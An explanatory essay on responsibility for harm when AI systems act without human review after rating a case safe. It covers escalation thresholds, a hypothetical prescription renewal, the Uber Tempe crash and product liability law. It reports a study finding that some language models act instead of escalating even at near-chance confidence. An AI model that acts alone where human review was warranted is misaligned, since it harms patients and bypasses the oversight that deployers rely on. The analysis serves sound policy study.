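# Who bears responsibility when an AI acts alone in situations it judged safe

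## How an AI system comes to act without asking

Under conditional autonomy, an AI system acts alone in some cases and must ask a person in others, depending on its own assessment. This is already common. Some cars drive themselves on certain roads and call the driver back when conditions change. Some medical software reports on the scans it rates as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In all of these systems, people look at only the part of the work that software selects.

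Letting an AI system act alone when it rates a case as safe saves people a lot of time. But sooner or later the system will rate a harmful case as safe and act on it without anyone having approved that act. Some writers would then hold the supervising person responsible, and others the company that made the system or the organisation that deployed it. Some philosophers think that none of them can fully answer for the harm.

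### From request to action

Suppose a clinic lets an AI system renew repeat prescriptions. When a request comes in, the system reads the patient's pharmacy record, asks about symptoms and other medicines, and concludes that a renewal is appropriate. Its safety gate, which can be a rule or a model, then rates whether the renewal is safe to carry out alone. Here the gate is a model, and it estimates a 1 percent probability that the renewal is a mistake. If the estimate is above a set level, called the escalation threshold, the system must escalate, meaning stop and pass the decision to a person. The clinic's threshold is 2 percent, so the system sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. At an estimate of 3 percent, it would have sent it to a doctor.

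The estimate is useful only if the gate is well calibrated, meaning that the chance of error it gives matches how often it is wrong. If it gives a group of renewals a 1 percent chance of error, about one in a hundred should turn out wrong. If five in a hundred do, the clinic is running a much higher risk than the 2 percent it thinks it has accepted.

Most real gates mix estimates with fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes a typical gate in which the system escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a set level, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Only the estimate involves judgement by the machine. A person wrote the list and set the limit in advance, and both apply however confident the system is. The clinic could add a similar rule that sends every opioid request to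 a doctor.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause that a designer fixes at a given step, and it happens every time. With escalation, the system decides when to stop, for instance because its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. The difference matters for responsibility when a clinic lets a bad renewal through unseen. If the clinic uses checkpoints, one can point to the person who chose not to put one there. If it relies on escalation, the clinic chose a method for sorting renewals that happened to miss this one, but it never chose to leave this one unseen.

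The amount of human review an AI system gets is a matter of degree. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of AI agents inside companies, has a five-step scale that runs from explicit approval of every action to no human review of individual actions. At the middle step, a person reads the collected logs each day. The clinic is at the next step, where the system escalates exceptions and nobody reviews the routine actions.

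### The four outcomes

Whatever the gate does, the case was in fact either harmless or dangerous, which gives four possible results.

| | The action would do no harm | The action would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system acts alone** | Acted rightly | Miss (a false negative) |
| **The system escalates** | False alarm (a false positive) | Rightly escalated |

Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests a month, and 20 of them would harm the patient if granted. The gate escalates 100 requests, of which 17 are dangerous and 83 harmless. The system grants the other 900 on its own, including the 3 dangerous requests that the gate missed. This gate is fairly good, since it catches 85 percent of the dangerous requests, and 299 of every 300 requests it lets through are harmless.

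But the doctor on duty that month sees all 83 false alarms and none of the 3 misses. False alarms take up the doctor's time, and the clinic hears about them at once. A miss looks like a success until somebody falls ill. So working with such a system every day tends to give the impression that it asks too often, even in a month when it should have asked more.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for a miss, when the system grants a dangerous request without escalating it. If the system escalates the request and the doctor grants it anyway, a person had the file open and made a decision, and we know roughly how to judge that. In a miss, no person considered the patient, because the system judged that no person was needed. The clinic relied on human review to guard against the system's errors, but it let the system determine when that review would happen.

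### The prescription case

On a Sunday evening, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes asks her clinic's AI to renew her metformin for 90 days. The kidneys clear metformin from the body. Three weeks earlier, a hospital blood test had shown a steep fall in her kidney function, but the hospital had not yet told her, and the clinic's AI cannot read hospital results. The AI asks whether anything about her health has changed, and she says no. The system estimates a 1 percent chance of error, which is below its threshold for human review, so it classes the renewal as routine and approves it. Over the following weeks the drug builds up in her blood, and she ends up in intensive care.

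The label on the box lists one of the clinic's doctors as the prescriber. That doctor was on call that evening and handled every request the system escalated, but never saw this one. If the system had escalated it, the doctor could have looked up the hospital result.

The woman and the clinic are invented, but the details are realistic. Utah is running a pilot of AI prescription renewals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns that recent kidney values and newly diagnosed kidney disease may be missing from the dispensing record. Pharmacy professor David Nau said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that in the later phases the AI will decide alone while a company doctor remains the listed prescriber.

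The clinic's AI should be compared with working clinicians, not with a perfect doctor. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also points out, clinicians often work through refill requests in a queue and give each one only a limited look. One of them might well have renewed the metformin too. The patient would be no better off, but a person would have seen the request and approved it.

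### The human decisions behind the gate

No person decided this case, but people in three roles made at least five choices that led to the renewal, with a regulator less directly involved. Every arrangement of this kind has these three roles. The maker designs and supplies the AI system, including its gate. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the clinic. The supervisor is the individual who starts, watches or signs for the system's work, here the doctor on the label.

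| Decision | Who took it in the prescription case |
|---|---|
| How to build the gate, and what information it can use | The maker, whose engineers designed it to work from pharmacy records and patients' answers |
| Where to set the threshold | The maker suggested 2 percent, and the clinic's medical director kept it |
| Which tasks to hand over | The clinic's managers, who put metformin on the list of drugs the AI may renew |
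| Who is on call, and for what | The clinic drew up the rota, and the doctor agreed to take escalated requests and to appear as prescriber |
| Whether to approve the system at all | A regulator, after reading the maker's test results |

The list could be longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) traces computer-related accidents to designers, engineers, technicians, managers, users, sellers and even policymakers, whose mistakes usually accumulate to cause them. In the prescription case, the hospital also belongs on the list because it had the one fact that mattered and was slow to pass it on.

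Some of these decisions are signed. *Recursive Governance* requires the head of the business line to score, from 1 to 10, the worst harm an agent's error could cause, and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign. A company that follows this procedure can later identify who judged the risk acceptable.

In other cases, the threshold for acting without asking comes with the model by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models a series of decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be in each case. In the basic version of the test, which gave no instruction about how cautious to be, they measured the level of accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. For Qwen3.5-9B this was about 55 percent, so it tended to act even when a prediction was little better than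 a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano it was 91 percent. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. The researchers add that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate, so a deployer who never thinks about a threshold still gets the model's. That deployer still seems to have set the threshold, by choosing the model without checking.

Safin and Balta take a similar view of autonomy in general. Following earlier work by Feng and colleagues, they treat it as a deliberate design decision, not a property that a system acquires by becoming more capable. A very capable system can still ask before every action if the people in charge want it to.

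### What "responsible" can mean

Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about who was responsible because they mean different things by "responsible." At least four meanings matter here.

Causal responsibility concerns only what produced the event. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down, but nobody blames the gasket. In this sense, the clinic's AI was responsible for the renewal, and the hospital's delay was partly responsible.

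Moral blame requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share at least three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The knowledge condition is the hardest to apply to the doctor. The doctor did not know that the request existed, and so could not have known that it was dangerous. Yet any doctor who works with such a system can know that it will miss something sooner or later. One of the main disagreements between the competing views is whether this general knowledge is enough to blame the doctor when a particular patient is harmed.

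Someone is legally liable when a court can order them to pay or make amends, which can happen even if they are not to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he owes the owner something, and they can think so without blaming him. Similarly, the clinic might owe the patient money even though nobody there behaved badly. Conversely, a second clinic with a reckless threshold but luckier patients may deserve more blame than the first, even though none of its patients has an injury to sue over.

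Someone also has a duty to explain to the patient what happened and why no doctor looked at her request. Safin and Balta note that European data protection law gives people rights to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them. This duty can fall on an organisation that is neither to blame nor liable. Fulfilling it depends on practical matters, such as whether anyone kept a record of the information the gate had and the threshold that applied that Sunday.

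All four meanings concern something that has already happened. People also use "responsibility" for the duties that come with a role, as when we say that a captain is responsible for the safety of the ship. These duties affect whom we hold responsible afterwards. We hold the captain responsible for a shipwreck because keeping the ship safe was the captain's job. The clinic may never have written down whether the doctor's job included the requests that the system never passed on.

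### Negligence and strict liability

Courts find liability by two main routes. One is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, so doing one's honest best is no defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case. A farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire but made the danger worse, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable, though it accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities.

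Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The injured person must still connect the harm to the defendant, but taking every precaution is not a defense.

If the patient sues for negligence, she has to show that a particular party was more likely than not careless, and each party has a defense. The doctor never received the request, the clinic used an approved system at the recommended setting, and the maker can say that its gate worked as designed on the information it had. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the dispute is over which of them should bear the loss.

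Philosophers disagree about whether that is fair. If the law should follow moral blame, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks, then strict liability is illegitimate, because it can reach people who could not have prevented the harm. Arthur Ripstein starts instead with the injured person, who is left with the loss if nobody else has to pay. In this case, that person is a woman who answered the system's questions truthfully.

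Judges have rarely had to choose between these approaches for medical AI. Discussing the Utah pilot in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello said that the courts had not worked out liability, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

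## The case for holding the supervising person responsible

The obvious person to hold responsible for the metformin renewal is the doctor named on the label. On this view, people who hand part of their work to a machine still answer for the result, much as a head chef answers for a dish an assistant cooked.

On this view, the doctor is responsible because they knew the system would sometimes miss a dangerous request and still agreed to work with it. They didn't need to know about this patient, just as someone who lends a car to a bad driver doesn't need to know which journey will end in a crash.

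The doctor also knows the setting better than the maker's engineers do. For example, the doctor may know that the local hospital is slow to pass on results and that people with diabetes often develop kidney trouble. A supervisor can usually act on such knowledge by pressing the clinic to take metformin off the list, checking some of the approved renewals, or switching the system off.

Supervisors who know they will never answer for what the system does alone also have little reason to find out how well it works. A doctor who expects to answer for every prescription renewal will want to know what information the system lacks before agreeing to be named as the prescriber. If the law excuses that doctor, the label names a prescriber who doesn't answer for the prescription.

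### Pilots, drivers and prescribers

For decades, aviation law has placed responsibility on the supervising person. Under a US federal rule, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that courts continued to hold pilots and airlines responsible as autopilots took over much of the flying.

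As Elish and Hwang read aviation rules, the pilot is responsible for the flight whether he leaves the autopilot off or relies on it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court held that the pilot had caused the crash by not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. A pilot who trusts the autopilot when it gives faulty information is also responsible.

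Lawsuits against makers have mostly failed. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot without noticing because its switch had no guard. The autopilot's maker, Bendix, won because its manual warned that this could happen.

There are exceptions. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot fault threw a plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A jury cleared the airline, but an appeal court reversed the verdict and required the airline to prove that nobody could have known of the cause or prevented it. In *Federal Insurance v. Piper*, another appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was good evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned.

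Evidence of a fault in the aircraft rarely survives a crash, and electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones. So pilots may take the blame partly because their mistakes are easier to show. A handful of cases can't establish how often this happens, and Elish and Hwang call the early rulings mixed. The rule about the pilot in command is firmer evidence for their claim, because it has stayed the same while cockpits have changed.

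Carmakers have taken a similar position on driver assistance. When Tesla released Autosteer in 2015, Elon Musk warned that the technology was not yet at the point "where a driver can abdicate responsibility" (quoted in Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Courts don't always hold the driver solely responsible, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* a jury found the company partly at fault.

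Similarly, a doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it even if a nurse or a computer prepared it, because the signature is meant to show that the doctor has considered it. Utah's pilot will formally keep this rule even once the AI decides alone. But a listed prescriber who never saw the request hasn't considered it, so the usual reason for holding the signer responsible no longer applies.

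### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which is designed to buckle in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force.

Blame can fall on the supervising person without anyone planning it. After a well-publicised accident, reporters want an explanation within days. Everyone can see what the person at the controls did, whereas investigators may need months to reconstruct the design decisions behind the accident.

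Equipment certification can have the same effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a set time to deal with a malfunction: three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in manoeuvring and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported those figures. If the autopilot meets the standard and the plane crashes anyway, then officially only the pilot can have failed. In the prescription case, the maker's defence that its gate worked as designed exposes the doctor to blame in the same way.

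Elish's earliest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and turned the pumps off. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline, and a presidential commission later wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident.

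Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they were working from bad information. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water in the steam generator directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The automatic system had the correct reading. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe but kept the reactor running.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which can't work without them, handed control to the pilots. The plane also switched into a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. One of the junior pilots responded wrongly by pulling the nose up.

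The cockpit made the mistake hard to notice. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed equipment, training and crew response, but American news reports led with the pilots. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, and that people lose skills they don't use. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

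The Paris court of appeal has since agreed with much of this. It convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). In its summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court held that Airbus had underrated the danger of the sensor failure and been slow to inform airlines, and that Air France had failed to train its crews for it, even after repeated incidents in 2008 and 2009.

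The companies argued that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, which is essentially the case for holding the supervisor responsible. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported that a lower court had acquitted the companies in 2023 because it found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the deaths. The appeal court held that the companies' contribution was indirect but certain. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Airbus (2026) has announced a further appeal.

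Headlines about the pilots had appeared by 2012, but the ruling came almost 17 years after the crash. The delay supports Elish's argument, which was about public blame rather than legal liability.

She does not think every failure ends this way. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians escaped most of the blame. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

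### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving software and ran the tests, so it was both maker and deployer. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed what the software did. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

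| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her for the first time, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
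| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely saw them do so. For more than four seconds after detecting her, the car rated the road ahead as safe.

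Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond a set limit, the software waited a second before braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. But it didn't alert the driver when that second began. The car covered about 60 feet in that time. By then it was too late to avoid Herzberg within the braking limit, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact.

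Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, ran simulations for the investigators in which the original system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are a best case.

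Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

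The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the fact that the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, crossed under the influence of drugs. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber could review video of its drivers but rarely did.

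The criminal case concerned only the driver. By 2019 Uber was clear of criminal liability while Vasquez still faced possible charges, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

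Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez to respond instantly. She clearly could not be expected to respond to the alert, since nobody can stop a car in 0.2 seconds, but her job was to watch the road rather than wait for an alert. When police returned to the site in the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague, standing in for Herzberg, from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

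### When blame is fair

Some supervisors are careless, and it would be odd to excuse Vasquez entirely because Uber was careless too. Blaming one doesn't have to mean blaming the other less. She could deserve some blame for not watching the road, and Uber could deserve at least as much for relying on a single bored person to catch its software's mistakes. Elish's complaint applies most strongly to the consequences, since only Vasquez ended up with a criminal record.

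The crash also does not settle whether blame keeps supervisors careful. Uber had banned its drivers from using phones and could dismiss them for it. In the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The threat of dismissal did not keep Vasquez's eyes on the road. But this kind of deterrence depends on the deployer checking for violations, and Uber checked so rarely that she had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

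Elish compares how much the operators in her cases knew and how far they could act on it. Her comparison suggests conditions for when it is fair to blame a supervisor for a particular harm:

- The supervisor knew that something was wrong, or would have known by doing the job properly.
- There was enough time to act on that knowledge.
- The supervisor had the authority to step in.
- There was a real alternative, meaning something that would probably have prevented the harm and that one can reasonably ask of a person in that job.

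The Therac-25 technicians do not meet the knowledge condition, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The operators at Three Mile Island largely fail to meet it too. The pilots of Flight 447 are a harder case. They had authority, a few minutes and a simple remedy, lowering the nose, but confusing warnings and poor training kept them from understanding their situation. Vasquez seems to meet all four conditions, since watching the road would have given her the knowledge and she could have braked at any time. The main point in her favour is that the job may have required more sustained attention than people can give, which experiments could test.

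### The doctor who was never asked

Vasquez had a duty to watch everything the car did, and she neglected it. The on-call doctor in the prescription case had agreed only to respond to the system's queries, and did so all evening.

Even a doctor who did the job properly would not have learned of the request. The drug took weeks to build up, which left plenty of time to step in, but nothing prompted the doctor to do so. The doctor had the authority to object or to refuse to appear as prescriber, but not to change the drug list or the threshold alone.

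The system approves 900 renewals a month on its own, and reading all of them would defeat the purpose of having it. The doctor could instead have checked a random 50 each month. The chance that this patient's request was among them is 50 in 900, or about 6 percent. The chance of including at least one of the month's three dangerous approvals is 16 percent, rising to about 64 percent over six months. So spot checks could teach the doctor a good deal about the gate, if the doctor also looked up hospital results, but they would probably not have helped this woman.

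It would therefore be unfair to blame the doctor for the decision to renew, which the doctor never made. But the doctor can still be at fault for more than the choice to delegate, because a supervisor remains responsible for how the delegation is managed. Suppose another patient had come to harm in the spring because the AI couldn't see a hospital result. From then on, the doctor would know about a specific gap in the system, not just that errors happen in general. Carrying on without telling the clinic would be the doctor's own fault. A doctor who had promised to check 50 renewals a month and didn't bother would also be at fault.

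Delegating can itself be careless. Before agreeing to take part, the doctor could have asked which records the system could read, and an honest answer would have revealed the problem with hospital results. How much blame the doctor deserves for not asking depends on whether the clinic or the maker should have disclosed the problem first.

The doctor's name on the label raises a separate problem. Patients reasonably take it to mean that a doctor considered their case, but the doctor let the clinic use it on prescriptions that no doctor had read. That was misleading even when the renewals were safe. The doctor deserves some criticism for this, but it is a much less serious failing than putting a patient in intensive care, and the clinic that designed the arrangement shares the blame.

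## The case for holding the maker responsible

The on-call doctor never saw the metformin request, but the maker had designed the gate that rated the request safe. On this view, the gate's safety judgement is part of the product, like a car's brakes, and the maker should be held responsible when it fails.

The maker is also best placed to see a pattern in the gate's errors. The clinic's gate misses three dangerous requests a month. If one miss in 20 puts a patient in hospital, the clinic will see such a case about once every seven months and may blame each one on bad luck. A maker that supplies 500 such clinics would learn of about 75 cases a month, enough to notice that many of them involved kidney results the system couldn't read. One update could protect patients in all 500 clinics. This assumes the clinics report their cases, but the maker can ask for that when it sells the system.

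American judges have used a similar argument for strict liability. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that the manufacturer should pay even without proof of carelessness. He reasoned that manufacturers can anticipate dangers and stop them recurring, which customers can't, and can spread the cost of injuries over everyone who buys the product. His court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

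The maker seems open to moral blame too. It had never heard of this patient, but neither had the doctor. The maker could have learned from its own tests that the gate would miss people with recent kidney trouble, and unlike the doctor, it could have changed the gate.

### Three kinds of defect

To hold the maker responsible under product liability law, the patient has to show that the gate was defective. The injury alone isn't enough, because products that operate exactly as they should can still injure people, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. In the US, the usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow although it doesn't bind them. It recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings.

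A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The clinic's copy of the gate would have such a defect if a faulty installation made it apply a threshold of 20 percent instead of 2 percent. A gate that misses dangerous requests as often as the maker expected from testing is working as designed, even though the maker meant it to stop them, because the maker designed it to estimate risk and knew that some estimates would be too low. The patient's complaint about such a miss therefore has to be about the design itself.

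A design is defective under the Restatement if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts usually apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the harm the alternative would prevent against its added cost and any loss of usefulness. States differ on what each side must prove. In Minnesota, for example, the plaintiff can bring a design case without proving that a feasible alternative existed, as Steenson explained in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998). In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

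Some states also use an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This consumer-expectation test works badly for thresholds, because hardly any patients have a view on whether a gate should miss one request in 1,000 or one in 5,000. It works better for the metformin case, because people may well expect a system that renews a drug cleared by the kidneys to check kidney function first.

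Finally, the maker can be liable for failing to warn. If it had told the clinic that the system can't access kidney tests done elsewhere, the medical director would have had a reason to take metformin off the list. A general notice that the AI makes mistakes would not have helped much.

### Was the threshold too loose?

Suppose the maker's gate handles a million renewals a year and misses 1,000 dangerous requests. A stricter threshold would miss 200 but send doctors 50,000 more requests, at $10 each. Was the looser threshold a design defect?

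The stricter setting costs $500,000 a year and escalates 800 dangerous requests that the gate would otherwise have granted. If doctors recognise 60 percent of them as dangerous, the change prevents 480 harmful renewals. Suppose one harmful renewal in 20 leads to a hospital stay, with total losses of $40,000, so the average harmful renewal costs $2,000. The stricter setting then prevents $960,000 of harm for $500,000, and the patient has a good case that the looser setting was defective.

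However, if a review costs $20 instead of $10, the stricter setting costs slightly more than it saves. It is also not worthwhile if doctors catch fewer than about 31 percent of the dangerous requests they receive. So the maker could defend a loose threshold by arguing that the human reviewers are not good enough to justify a strict one. A full calculation would also count the patients who run out of medicine while they wait.

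The patient must then show that the looser setting caused her injury. The stricter setting would have escalated 80 percent of the missed requests, and doctors would have caught 60 percent of those. On these statistics alone, a patient among the 1,000 would have had a 48 percent chance of avoiding injury, just short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the gate's records show that the stricter setting would have escalated her request, the figure rises to 60 percent, so her case could depend on whether anyone kept the gate's estimate for that request.

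A jury may also object to a maker weighing the cost of safety against lives. W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly for having done so. An escalation threshold is a written record of that sort of choice. But a maker that skips the calculation still releases its system with a threshold.

Lawyers for the woman on metformin would probably do better to propose a fixed rule than a lower threshold. The gate estimated a 1 percent chance of error because it lacked her hospital result, and a threshold low enough to catch her request would also have escalated a great many harmless ones. A fixed rule could send metformin renewals to a doctor unless the system can see a recent kidney test, which would add reviews for only a few drugs. The maker could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, since Utah's AI office has described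 it in a public memorandum.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability for defective products to software. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even if the user only reaches it through the cloud. The recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasoning, add that AI providers count as manufacturers. A company that sells another firm's system under its own name also counts as one. If one company's faulty model makes another company's product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Free and open-source software is exempt when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial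 activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The patient doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although doing so might help her. She can't prove a defect just by showing that a better product exists, such as a gate released next year that misses fewer cases.

Courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed in that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A safety gate is much like a smoke alarm, since it is meant to detect danger and alert somebody. The maker could reply that the product is the whole renewal system, whose purpose is to supply medicine. And even a smoke alarm that misses one fire isn't automatically defective, because courts weigh the failure alongside other circumstances. Still, the provision gives European patients an argument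 unusually well suited to cases where the gate misses a danger.

The directive also covers systems that change after sale. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but they lose this defence if the cause was software under their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the gate's calibration worsens over two years while the maker could have updated it, the maker can't rely on good test results from launch.

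A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer. This might apply to a clinic that altered the gate to ignore opioid warnings, but probably not to one that chose a threshold from the options the maker provided.

### What the patient has to prove

She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union has made this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, this can include documents the maker has to compile for the purpose. She could ask for the record of her request, including the gate's estimate, and the gate's error rates on patients with kidney disease.

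The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, much as in Escola's case. A miss will rarely count as an obvious malfunction, because from the outside the system appears to be working normally.

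Another presumption will probably matter more for AI. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A maker might use this defence for a strange failure that no researcher had described, but a missing kidney test isn't one. The maker also can't reduce what it owes by pointing to the hospital's delay, because the contributions of third parties don't count against the patient. Her own negligence could reduce it, but she answered the system's questions truthfully.

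The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain losses.

| What the AI does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Renews a drug that puts a patient in intensive care | Yes, including lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows |
| Deletes family photos from a personal computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes files that a freelancer used for both work and private life | No |
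| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Starts a fire that destroys a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes, for the laptop |
| Loses a customer's savings in bad trades | No |
| Leaks private messages | No, although data protection law may offer compensation |

It looks odd to treat the freelancer's laptop differently from the files on it. Lawmakers excluded data with any professional use because they feared too many lawsuits. The directive therefore offers little to someone whose coding agent wrongly rates a command as safe and wipes a project.

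### National laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

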